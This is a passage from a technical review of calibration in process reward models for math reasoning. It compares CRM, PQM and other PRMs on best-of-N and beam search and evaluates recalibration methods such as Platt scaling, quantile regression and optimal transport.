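AUPRC is a poor measure of whether scores mean the same thing across problems, because it also depends on accuracy. A reward model that gave 1 to every right solution and 0 to every wrong one would have an AUPRC of 1, compared with 0.86 for the model that returns success rates. Both are calibrated on each problem, so their scores mean the same thing on the easy problem and the hard one. Their AUPRCs differ because the first model is better at separating right solutions from wrong ones. CRM's lead of 0.020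 on MATH500 could have the same cause.

### Telling right from wrong answers to one question

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use a nearly identical thought experiment, with success rates of 95% and 5%, to explain a puzzle in their results. They study a language model's confidence in its complete answers, not a PRM's step scores. Their method samples several answers to a question, asks the model how confident it is in each, and takes a vote weighted by confidence. The weight of answer $i$ is proportional to $e^{c_i/T}$, where $c_i$ is the confidence and $T$ controls how much confidence matters. Adding a constant to every confidence on a question leaves the weights unchanged, so the vote needs no common scale across questions.

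Surprisingly, the best-calibrated confidence scores helped the vote least. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore introduced within-question discrimination, which pairs each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question. The measure is the share of these pairs, pooled across questions, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A question with 15 right answers out of 30 contributes 225 pairs, one with 27 contributes 81, and one with 30 contributes none, so questions of medium difficulty get the most weight. If every answer's score equaled its question's success rate, all pairs would be tied. The formula gives no credit for ties, but such scores would get 50% if each tie counted as half, as in a coin toss.

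The comparison covers four ways of measuring confidence, with results averaged over nine language models and four sets of questions. The ECE and Brier scores were computed after a simple recalibration. The last column shows how much less sampling a weighted vote over ten answers needs than an ordinary majority vote of the same accuracy.

| Source of the confidence score | ECE | Brier | Within-question discrimination | Sampling saved |
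|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response's text | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability that the model gives to answering 1 | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% |

The stated 0 or 1 has an almost perfect ECE but barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The method in the bottom row uses the probability of the same kind of verdict instead. An unweighted vote needs 18.6 answers on average to match a vote over ten answers weighted by that probability. Reducing the probability to 0 or 1 creates ties, which may lose much of the information about individual answers.

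Within-question discrimination ranks the four methods in the same order as their sampling savings, but ECE does not. This comparison covers only four methods, and it doesn't show that calibration and discrimination work against each other, since the method that saved the most sampling also had the second-best ECE and Brier score. For PRMs too, a measure computed over many questions can be a poor guide to choices within one, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues could have computed within-question discrimination from the same scored solutions they used for AUPRC. Without it, the nearest substitute is best-of-N accuracy, which depends only on the top-scored solution to each problem.

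### Best-of-N

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The bottom row is the highest percentage any reward model could achieve.

| Reward model | GSM-Plus, N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 | MATH500, N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 66.8 | 66.4 | 65.7 | 51.6 | 51.8 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary PRM | 67.6 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
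| PQM | 68.5 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 55.8 |
| Implicit PRM | 65.5 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| CRM | 67.8 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| At least one right solution | 79.2 | 82.2 | 85.5 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 90.2 |

With 32 solutions per problem on MATH500, CRM solves 56.6%, the ordinary PRM 55.2% and PQM 54.8%. CRM's lead over the ordinary PRM is seven problems out of 500. If the two models had different outcomes on 50 problems, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{50}/500$, or 1.4 points, which is as large as the lead. All five models are far below the ceiling of 84.6%.

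Across both datasets, two backbones and five values of N, CRM has the highest accuracy in 11 of 20 comparisons, PQM in five and the ordinary PRM in four. PQM leads on GSM-Plus with the Qwen backbone for N up to 32, and on MATH500 with the Llama backbone for N of 8 and 16. CRM leads on MATH500 with both backbones for N of 32 and above. So CRM is probably slightly better at ranking solutions to the same problem.

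On GSM-Plus, PQM had by far the lowest AUPRC of the three, yet with the Qwen backbone it beat the ordinary PRM in best-of-N at every value of N, by 0.8 to 1.3 points. One would expect this from a reward model that ranks well within each problem but lacks a common scale across problems. It would be the study's best evidence that a model can have the first ability without the second, but Zhang and colleagues don't specify which backbone they used for the AUPRC figures. If it was Llama, PQM's low AUPRC could simply mean that it was a worse reward model, since with that backbone it did worse than the ordinary PRM at every value of N.

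Several other experiments in the study compare only answers to the same question. With a weaker generator, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 was 41.6% for CRM, 40.4% for PQM and 38.0% for the ordinary PRM. When Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on reasoning in other subjects and chose among 64 answers, CRM was ahead in biology, business, history and physics, while PQM was ahead in health by 0.7 points. CRM also beat two PRMs that write out reasoning before scoring a step. With 16 solutions per problem, CRM solved 56.4% of MATH500, GenPRM 55.2% and R-PRM 51.2%. Other teams had trained and released GenPRM and R-PRM, so their training data differed from CRM's.

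The reinforcement learning experiments are also relevant here because their method compares each response with other responses to the same question. A Qwen2.5-Math-7B generator trained only on CRM's scores solved 77.8% of MATH500, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 72.0% for PQM. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 13 of 30 problems (43.3%), compared with 3 (10.0%) for the ordinary PRM and 4 (13.3%) for PQM. Adding a reward for correct final answers to CRM's scores raised accuracy on MATH500 to 80.4% but lowered it on the AIME to 10 problems (33.3%), so small differences on 30 problems mean little. The gap between 13 problems and 4 is harder to dismiss, and it suggests CRM's rewards are much better for training. But comparability across problems is at most one of several possible reasons, since rewards from the ordinary PRM and PQM led the generator to produce long, repetitive text.

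### Beam search

CRM's lead is larger in beam search. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems that a Qwen2.5-3B generator solved with reward models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward model | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 51.9 | 57.7 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 52.1 | 55.7 | 59.9 | 60.1 |
| PQM | 52.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| Implicit PRM | 49.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
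| CRM | 56.1 | 60.6 | 62.9 | 64.1 |

Each number is the best result from three beam sizes, where the beam size $b$ is the number of prefixes the search keeps in each round. Zhang and colleagues picked the best size separately for each reward model using the test results, which makes all the numbers slightly too high. This doesn't explain CRM's lead, because at N = 100 its worst beam size still gave 63.6%, higher than any other model's best result.

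Zhang and colleagues also report that CRM's lead over the best competitor widens as N grows. On MATH500, the lead does widen with the smaller Qwen backbone, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 1.4 points at N = 4 to 4.2 at N = 100. With the 7B backbone, it stays at about 3 points throughout. With Llama-3.1-8B as both the generator and the backbone, CRM leads by about 1 point at N = 4 but trails PQM by 0.3 at N = 100.

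The CRM paper attributes CRM's success to its ability to compare separate paths as well as prefixes that share their earlier steps. Beam search works on one problem at a time, so any benefit from comparability would have to come from comparing separate paths within that problem.

### Does the gain come from comparing separate paths?

The appendix of the CRM paper lists accuracy for every beam size, which allows a rough test of whether CRM's advantage comes from comparing separate paths. At N = 4, a search that keeps one prefix compares only candidates with the same earlier steps, while one that keeps all four chooses only among the finished solutions. A search that keeps two makes both kinds of comparison. If the advantage does come from comparing separate paths, it should be small when the search keeps one prefix.

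The table shows CRM's accuracy minus PQM's, in percentage points, at N = 4. Gaokao2023 contains problems from outside the training distribution.

| Backbone and test set | One prefix kept | Two kept | All four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | +3.8 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | +1.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | −0.7 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gaokao2023 | +2.4 | +0.7 | −1.7 |
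| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gaokao2023 | −0.2 | +4.2 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gaokao2023 | +0.3 | −0.7 | +1.6 |

With the 7B backbone on MATH500, CRM leads by 3.8 points when every comparison is between prefixes with the same earlier steps, and by 0.3 when the only comparison is between separate solutions. If CRM's advantage came from better comparison between paths, the second lead should be the larger one. Llama does show that pattern on MATH500, with CRM slightly behind when the search keeps one prefix and 1.9 points ahead when it keeps all four. The 1.5B model on Gaokao2023 does best with two prefixes, which would also fit the paper's explanation.

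Some of these differences could be noise. Each accuracy is an average over three random seeds, with a "±" that Zhang and colleagues don't define. On 500 problems, a single run's accuracy is always a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. For the 7B backbone, adding the "±" to the average always gives such a multiple, so the "±" is probably the distance from the average to the best seed. With one prefix kept, CRM has 56.07 ± 0.53 and PQM 52.27 ± 1.53. On this reading, PQM's best seed reached 53.8% and CRM's worst was at least 55.0%, so the seeds don't overlap. They do overlap with all four kept, where CRM has 51.20 ± 1.00 and PQM 50.87 ± 0.73. For Llama with all four kept, CRM has 40.20 ± 0.40 and PQM 38.27 ± 0.93, and the seeds don't overlap. But if the seeds changed only the search and not the training of the reward models, a lucky training run would have raised all three results together.

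The results at larger values of N suggest that Llama's pattern is due to chance. When the search keeps all its candidates, CRM leads PQM by 1.9 points with Llama at N = 4, but trails by 0.8 at N = 8 and 0.5 at N = 20. Across the three backbones and these three values of N on MATH500, CRM beats PQM in only three of the nine searches that keep all candidates, and trails by 0.2 points on average. In the 18 searches that discard some prefixes, CRM wins 16 times and leads by 1.5 points on average.

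CRM's advantage over PQM therefore seems to come from choosing better which prefixes to discard during the search, rather than from choosing better among finished solutions. CRM may still be better at comparing separate unfinished paths, since most of the 18 searches make such comparisons. However, searches that keep one prefix use the reward model in every round, while those that keep all four use it once, so if CRM is better in general, that has more chances to affect the result when the search keeps one.

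With one prefix, all the candidates share their earlier steps, which contribute the same factors to every candidate's $S(t)$. The ranking therefore depends only on $1-h(t)$, the score of the latest step. The product that links CRM's scores into one probability has no effect on the search, and CRM acts as an ordinary step classifier. Even so, with the 7B backbone it solved 56.1% of MATH500, compared with 50.9% for the ordinary PRM, so in this setting it must have been better at scoring single steps.

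One possible reason is that CRM makes better use of its labels, as Zhang and colleagues argue on other grounds. With all the step labels, CRM's best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 was 56.6% and the ordinary PRM's was 54.6%. When they gave each model half of its labels, the accuracies were 55.0% and 52.0%. With a quarter of the labels, the results were mixed, and the ordinary PRM was ahead for N = 16 and N = 32. Better use of labels also wouldn't explain the Llama result, where the ordinary PRM did slightly better than CRM when the search kept one prefix.

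The implicit PRM's results don't fit the path explanation either. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weakness to step scores that can't be compared across samples. With the 7B backbone at N = 4, it solved 49.5% of problems when the search kept all four candidates, 45.7% when it kept two and 42.1% when it kept one. If the main problem were comparing separate paths, keeping one prefix should have helped, because the model then only had to choose between next steps for that prefix. Instead, it did worst there. When choosing among eight complete solutions, it did about as well as the ordinary PRM, at 54.1% and 53.6% respectively. So its scores seem to be usable for complete solutions but misleading for single steps, as one would expect from a loss that trains only their total.

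A second set of results comes from Chen and colleagues, whose model BiRM adds an estimate of future success to an estimate of correctness so far. They used almost the same search procedure, also with three seeds, and report every beam size. An estimate of future success might help most in comparing separate paths, since their prospects can differ widely. On MATH500, over three backbones and N of 4, 8 and 20, BiRM beat their ordinary PRM by 0.6 points on average when the search kept one prefix and by 0.9 when it kept all of them. That difference of 0.3 is far too small to matter when many individual results vary by a point or more between seeds. The weight on the estimate of future success also differed between test sets, which gave BiRM an adjustable setting that the ordinary PRM didn't have.

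### Experiments that would isolate comparability

The data needed to compare scores across problems may already exist, since best-of-128 on MATH500 produced 64,000 scored solutions. One could check what share of the solutions that a reward model scored between 0.75 and 0.85 are right at each of the dataset's five difficulty levels. If 80% are right at level 1 and 50% at level 5, the score doesn't mean the same thing on easy and hard problems, whatever the AUPRC. Repeating this for all five reward models, and for an ordinary PRM with multiplied step scores, would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the multiplication. Checking scores in the middle of a solution would require rollouts from each prefix instead of the final answers.

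To help interpret the AUPRC figures, one could draw a random constant for each problem and add it to all of CRM's scores on that problem. This would lower the AUPRC without changing the results of best-of-N or beam search. One could then increase the size of the constants until CRM's AUPRC on GSM-Plus fell from 0.850 to PQM's 0.799, which would show how large PQM's offsets between problems would have to be to explain its lower AUPRC. If they were implausibly large, a difference in accuracy would be the better explanation.

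For beam search, one could run each reward model under two selection rules. Suppose the search keeps two prefixes and extends each twice. The usual rule keeps the best two of the four candidates, even if both extend the same prefix. An alternative rule keeps the better continuation of each prefix, so it never compares separate paths. A problem would count as solved if either finished solution is right, so that the final choice between them doesn't affect the result. The gain from switching to the usual rule would then show how much comparing paths with that reward model helps. If CRM gained clearly more than PQM and the ordinary PRM across several training runs, not only several search seeds, that would support Zhang and colleagues' explanation. If all three gained about the same, CRM's lead would have to come from better judgements of single steps.

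## Tests of methods that put scores on a common scale

Recalibration adjusts a PRM's scores after training, and which errors it can correct depends on the information it uses. Some methods use only the score, so a 0.8 becomes the same new number on every problem. Others compare the score with the scores of alternative solutions to the same problem, or use the text of the problem and prefix.

### One map for every problem

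Temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds, $\text{logit}(r) = \log\frac{r}{1-r}$, by a constant and converts the result back into a probability. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. With $\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) writes the two maps as

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(r)}{T}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(r) + b\bigr) .$$

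With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. No temperature can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so temperature scaling cannot correct a PRM that gives 0.99 to prefixes that succeed one time in ten. Platt scaling can make this correction because $b$ shifts every score. With $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, 0.9 becomes 0.55 and 0.6 becomes 0.17.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) defines isotonic regression for step scores as fitting the non-decreasing function that best predicts observed success rates from the scores. The method assumes no formula for that function. Histogram binning cuts the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and replaces each score with the success rate of its bin.

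Temperature scaling keeps all solutions in the same order, whether they belong to one problem or many, and so does Platt scaling if $a$ is positive, so neither changes the AUPRC of a pooled ranking. Isotonic regression can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two solutions, while histogram binning can do both. For example, if prefixes scored between 0.7 and 0.8 succeed more often than those scored between 0.8 and 0.9, a prefix at 0.75 ranks above one at 0.85 after binning.

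Each of these maps gives a score the same value on every problem. As shown earlier, Qwen2.5-7B got at least 79% of its attempts right on MATH500 problems with a starting score of 0.99 or more, but at most 12% on AIME problems with starting scores in that range. A bin that covers all these scores gives both groups the same value, so its errors on the two groups add up to at least 0.67, whatever that value is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly objects to using a single Platt or isotonic fit for reward models, because one score can correspond to different probabilities for a coding question and a creative writing prompt. It suggests separate calibration data for different kinds of prompt.

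### Normalising within each problem

Another approach replaces a score with its rank among the scores of other answers to the same problem. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call the result a calibrated reward, although it has nothing to do with observed frequencies of success. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ it is

$$C(x,y) = \Pr\bigl(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\bigr) ,$$

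where $z$ is a random answer to the same prompt from a fixed reference model. An answer that beats 80 of 100 sampled answers gets 0.8, whatever the rewards were.

This removes any constant that a reward model adds to one prompt's rewards, along with any other distortion that preserves the order of the answers, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. Balashankar and colleagues found that the distortion differed between prompts when they scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and compared the scores with their ranks.

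But the same step removes all information about difficulty. Balashankar and colleagues prove that if no two answers tie, the ranks of the reference model's answers spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt. The average rank is therefore 0.5 whether the model almost always solves the problem or almost never does. This suits InfAlign, which trains a language model to give better answers than the reference model to the same prompt.

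It works much less well for a pooled ranking. In the earlier example with ten solutions to each of two problems, nine solutions to the easy problem were right and one to the hard problem was. Suppose a PRM orders the solutions to each problem perfectly. The second-best solutions to the two problems then get the same rank, although only the one to the easy problem is right. If tied solutions enter the list together, the AUPRC is 0.69, lower than the 0.86 from giving every solution its problem's success rate as a score.

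A z-score subtracts the problem's average score and divides by the standard deviation. If a PRM gives 1 to every right solution and 0 to every wrong one, right solutions get a z-score of 0.33 on the easy problem and 3 on the hard one. Right solutions still rank above wrong ones when the two problems are pooled, but two solutions that are equally certain to be right now have very different scores. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses z-scores to make step rewards comparable when training a medical language model. It computes them within groups of steps that have similar context and retrieved evidence, so a high reward means that a step was better than the alternatives at a similar point.

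Ranks also require several solutions to each problem. Balashankar and colleagues show that with $K$ sampled answers, the estimated rank is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% certainty, this is 0.14 with the 100 samples per prompt that they used and 0.48 with eight. A system that has to decide how many solutions to sample has no ranks to use yet.

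*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) uses both relative and absolute information for questions whose answer options combine several statements. Its logistic regression takes each statement's z-score within the question, its rank within the question, and the question's highest score. A statement that ranks first among low scores can therefore get a different probability from one that ranks first among high scores.

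### Quantile regression on rollouts

Park and colleagues recalibrate by fine-tuning the PRM, so the new score can depend on everything in the problem and prefix. They took 500 problems from the MATH training set and measured success rates with rollouts, as they did for their tests. They trained the PRM to predict these rates, so the new score estimates the success rate of the generator that produced the rollouts.

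The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to some of them, here in every fourth layer. A new output head gives three numbers instead of one, all initially equal to the original score. After training, they should be the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. Prefixes that look alike to the PRM can have different success probabilities, and the 10% output should be lower than about 90% of them. Park and colleagues want this cautious forecast because an average would be too high for many prefixes, and their system would then draw too few samples.

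The training loss for the quantile at level $\beta$, known as the pinball loss, is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - \hat r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ \hat r - \tilde p) ,$$

where $\tilde p$ is the observed success rate and $\hat r$ is the output. Suppose the 10% output is 0.625 but only two of eight rollouts succeed. The loss is 0.9 × 0.375, or 0.34. If the output is 0.25 and five rollouts succeed, the error is just as large but the loss is 0.1 × 0.375, or 0.04. Overestimates cost nine times as much as underestimates, and this balance makes the loss lowest when 10% of the observed rates fall below the output. At $\beta = 0.5$, both errors cost the same, and the best output is the median.

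The table gives the ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after fine-tuning, with the median as the forecast. The last column gives the approximate ECE on AIME of a forecaster that always predicts 0. This ECE equals the generator's success rate.

| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME, always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
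| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.089 |

The ECE fell for every generator on both datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.355 to 0.098 on AIME but only from 0.098 to 0.086 on MATH500. The AIME figures look less impressive next to the last column, because the fine-tuned PRM is clearly better than a constant prediction of 0 only for R1-Qwen-7B.

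The constant would do very badly on MATH500, however, with an ECE of about 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuned PRM has a small error on both datasets, so its average forecast can't be far from the success rate on either. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average must be at least 0.71 on MATH500 and at most about 0.19 on AIME. Before fine-tuning, the averages were about 0.90 and 0.44. The new scores therefore track the difference in difficulty between the datasets much better than the old ones.

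ECE doesn't measure how well a PRM's forecasts track differences within a dataset. A PRM that forecast 0.80 for every MATH500 prefix and 0.09 for every AIME prefix would have an ECE close to zero on both. There is some evidence that the fine-tuned PRM does track these differences, because the number of samples computed from its forecasts is about four times as high for the hardest MATH500 problems as for the easiest.

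High forecasts on AIME also remain unreliable. With all bins weighted equally, the calibration error for Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 0.389 to 0.283 on AIME and rose from 0.098 to 0.123 on MATH500. Some of the remaining error may come from using the median. If seven of ten indistinguishable prefixes never succeed and three succeed 60% of the time, the median success rate is 0 but the average is 0.18, so even a correct median forecast adds to the ECE.

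Park and colleagues also describe a correction that guarantees that the 10% output lies below the true probability for 90% of prefixes. The correction sets aside part of the calibration data, measures how far the output exceeds the observed rate on each prefix, and lowers all outputs by enough to put 90% of them at or below the observed rate. The guarantee applies only to prefixes drawn in the same way as the calibration data, so it does not extend to AIME. Even on similar data, the 90% is an average across all prefixes, so the output could lie below the true probability for 99% of prefixes from easy problems and 81% of an equal number from hard ones.

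### Why the simple maps did worse on AIME

Park and colleagues compared their fine-tuning method with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. These simpler methods often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose success the PRM overestimates almost everywhere, but they typically calibrated poorly on AIME. Fine-tuning reduced calibration error more. The Math-Shepherd model showed the same pattern. ReasonEval was better calibrated than the Qwen PRM before fine-tuning, but the Qwen PRM was the best calibrated of the three PRMs afterward.

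They argue that simple maps shift or rescale all scores in the same way, which works only if the PRM overestimates every prefix or underestimates every prefix. Fine-tuning can also use the type of question and the position of the step. They are right about this added context, but simple maps don't require all the errors to be in the same direction. An isotonic map can raise low scores and lower high ones, and on AIME nearly all the errors were overestimates anyway.

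A more likely reason is the change of dataset. A score near 1 usually goes with a high success rate on MATH problems, but on AIME it goes with a low one. A map fitted on MATH therefore leaves such a score fairly high, which is too high for AIME, while a map fitted on AIME would lower it too far for MATH500. A fine-tuned PRM can score the two differently if it detects from the text that the AIME problem is harder.

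### Optimal transport

The pinball loss doesn't prevent predicted quantiles from crossing. A PRM might give 0.5 as the 10% quantile for a prefix and 0.4 as the median, which is impossible for any distribution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) rules this out with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability.

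The best plan for moving points to a set of targets is the one with the smallest sum of squared distances. Suppose points at 0 and 1 must move to 0.2 and 0.9. Keeping them in order gives a sum of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, while letting them cross gives 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45. On a line, the best plan always keeps the points in order. If the starting points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best plan sends 0.1 to the 10% quantile of the target distribution, 0.5 to its median, and so on, so the plan is the target's quantile function.

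Ma and colleagues learn this function with neural networks, using the same kind of rollout data as Park and colleagues. They define it as the slope of a convex function, so it never decreases, and a higher quantile never gets a lower value. This fixed order applies only to the quantiles of a single prefix. The function also depends on the PRM's internal state after reading the prefix, so two prefixes with the same original score can get different forecasts, and the ranking of prefixes can change. Users can get any quantile without retraining, whereas quantile regression provides only the levels chosen in advance.

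The table gives the average reduction in ECE over the same six generators. A negative number means calibration was worse with the method than with the raw scores.

| PRM | MATH500, transport | MATH500, quantile regression | AIME, transport | AIME, quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.5% | 47.1% | 51.6% | 25.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.7% | 22.7% | 32.5% | 19.5% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 9.0% | −1.2% | −48.4% | −56.3% |

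AIME is the fairer test, because the MATH500 figures include problems that both methods trained on. Transport did better than quantile regression with all three PRMs, but on AIME both methods made the Math-Shepherd model's calibration worse on average. Most of the average increase in error comes from two generators, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, for which transport raised the ECE from 0.22 to about 0.55. With ReasonEval and Qwen2.5-7B, transport also raised the ECE, from 0.098 to 0.199 on MATH500 and from 0.589 to 0.668 on AIME.

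Ma and colleagues attribute failures of recalibration to PRMs that rank solutions unreliably and so provide no good signal. The pattern of failures doesn't fit this explanation well. In Park and colleagues' best-of-64 tests on MATH500, the Math-Shepherd model chose better solutions than ReasonEval for every generator, yet recalibration made its calibration on AIME worse on average and improved ReasonEval's. Ma and colleagues also say that their method is sensitive to differences between training and test problems and helps less when a PRM is already well calibrated. Both explanations fit better, because the Math-Shepherd model's calibration errors on AIME before recalibration were the smallest of the three PRMs for every generator.

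These results don't show that transport beats Park and colleagues' method. The quantile regression in the table trains only a linear layer on the PRM's internal state and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For the Qwen PRM and Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, it reduced the ECE from 0.564 to 0.473, and transport reduced it to 0.301. Park and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced it from 0.355 to 0.098 in their own measurements. The raw errors should match, since the PRM, generator and benchmark are the same. Different bins can't fully explain the gap, because the raw Brier scores also differ (0.489 against 0.289). Still, fine-tuning removed 72% of the raw error, while transport removed 47%. Changing the network itself may matter more than the choice between quantile regression and transport, but testing this would require a comparison on identical data.

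### A two-parameter fit with 100 labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report much better results with a simple map in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They work at FuturixAI and test the company's own model, FxAI-DM, which is built on a language model with 27 billion parameters. Given a question such as whether a step is correct, the model returns a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. They ask each question with the options in both orders, average the probabilities, and apply Platt scaling.

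Step scores were tested against the human labels in ProcessBench, where a label means a whole annotated solution. The method in the second row of the table uses the same underlying language model as FxAI-DM but reads that model's ordinary probabilities for the option letters.

| Judge | ECE, no labels | ECE, 100 labels | Brier, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Underlying language model | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
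| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | 0.012 | 0.051 |

With 100 labels, all three have an ECE of about 0.01, including the PRM that Park and colleagues found to be badly calibrated. The two results are compatible because this study measured calibration against validity, while Park and colleagues measured it against success. The calibration and test solutions came from random halves of the same benchmark, so the test doesn't show whether a map fitted on easy problems works on hard ones.

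Some evidence suggests that easy and hard problems need different maps. Without labels, FxAI-DM had an F1 of 85.8 on GSM8K and 70.5 on OlympiadBench. When the map and a cut-off were fitted to 100 solutions, its F1 fell to 81.6 on GSM8K and rose to 73.6 on OlympiadBench. One would expect this if a single cut-off had to suit both benchmarks, although noise from the small calibration set could also contribute.

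Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested a preference-trained reward model, and their results show that a large drop in ECE can mean little. On whole answers from five domains, the model's raw scores implied that 90% were right, when 47% were. Platt scaling with 100 labels lowered its ECE from 0.455 to 0.073, but its Brier score was still 0.217, compared with 0.249 for a constant prediction of 0.47. The fit mostly corrected the average, and the scores remained only slightly more informative than a constant.

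To test whether a calibration map transfers, the researchers fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 answers to MATH problems and applied it unchanged to other domains. These scores predict whether a final answer is right rather than whether a step is. Each pair of numbers gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after the MATH fit.

| Domain | Answers right | FxAI-DM | Underlying language model |
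|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 36% | 0.084 → 0.048 | 0.133 → 0.062 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 50% | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39% | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 60% | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

For FxAI-DM, the map reduced the error in every domain, but Agnihotri and Kapoor count code as an exception because its error was still large, at 0.142. Before the fit, answers that scored above 0.9 were right 94% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 74% on code and 76% on GPQA. They suggest that a judge can't determine which hidden test a program will fail unless it runs the program. Refitting the map on 100 code answers lowered the error on code to 0.090.

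For the underlying language model, the correction fitted on MATH made calibration worse in all four other domains. It lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.69, so it is stronger than the correction for FxAI-DM, which lowers the same score to 0.85. Whether a correction transfers therefore depends on the model that produced the scores as well as on the domains.

The map fitted to FxAI-DM's scores also failed on harder mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor used the scores as rewards to train a small language model. On the full set of training problems, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of right answers. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in that run. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the map on about 100 answers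 to hard problems, but did not test this.

### When a simple map carries over

The findings disagree less once one compares how much the share of right answers changed.

| Fit and test | What the score predicts | Share right, fit → test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, MATH to AIME, with Qwen2.5-7B | Success from a prefix | about 80% → 9% | Simple maps did poorly |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, MATH to other domains | Whether a final answer is right | 36% → 39–60% | Error fell for one model and rose for the other |
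| Agnihotri and Kapoor, MATH to hard problems | Whether a final answer is right | 36% → 17% | Scores 0.11 too high on average |

A simple model shows why this share matters. Suppose the scores of right answers have the same distribution $f_R$ on easy and hard problems, and the scores of wrong answers have the same distribution $f_W$. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is right, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that an answer with score $s$ is right as

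$$\log\frac{f_R(s)}{f_W(s)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} .$$

Only the second term depends on the dataset's difficulty. When the share of correct answers falls from 36% to 17%, the log-odds drop by 1.0, and a calibrated score of 0.9 should become 0.77. When the share falls from 80% to 9%, the log-odds drop by 3.7, and 0.9 should become 0.18. A map fitted on the easier data does not make these corrections.

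This doesn't explain the errors on code. More answers were right on code than on MATH, so under the model, scores should be higher, not lower. The judge was also worse at recognising wrong answers on code, so $f_W$ itself changed. Predicting success from a prefix adds another difficulty, because the result also depends on the generator and the remaining steps.

Simple maps can do well even for multicalibration, which means calibration within many groups at once. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* cites experiments in which Platt and temperature scaling performed about as well as more elaborate methods with theoretical guarantees. Those experiments did not test PRMs on problems harder than their calibration data. If the groups are datasets or difficulty levels, a few labelled solutions from each can provide the missing shift. If every problem is its own group, the shift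 depends on the generator's success rate on that problem, which is usually what the PRM is supposed to predict.

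## Experiments that set budgets and thresholds across problems

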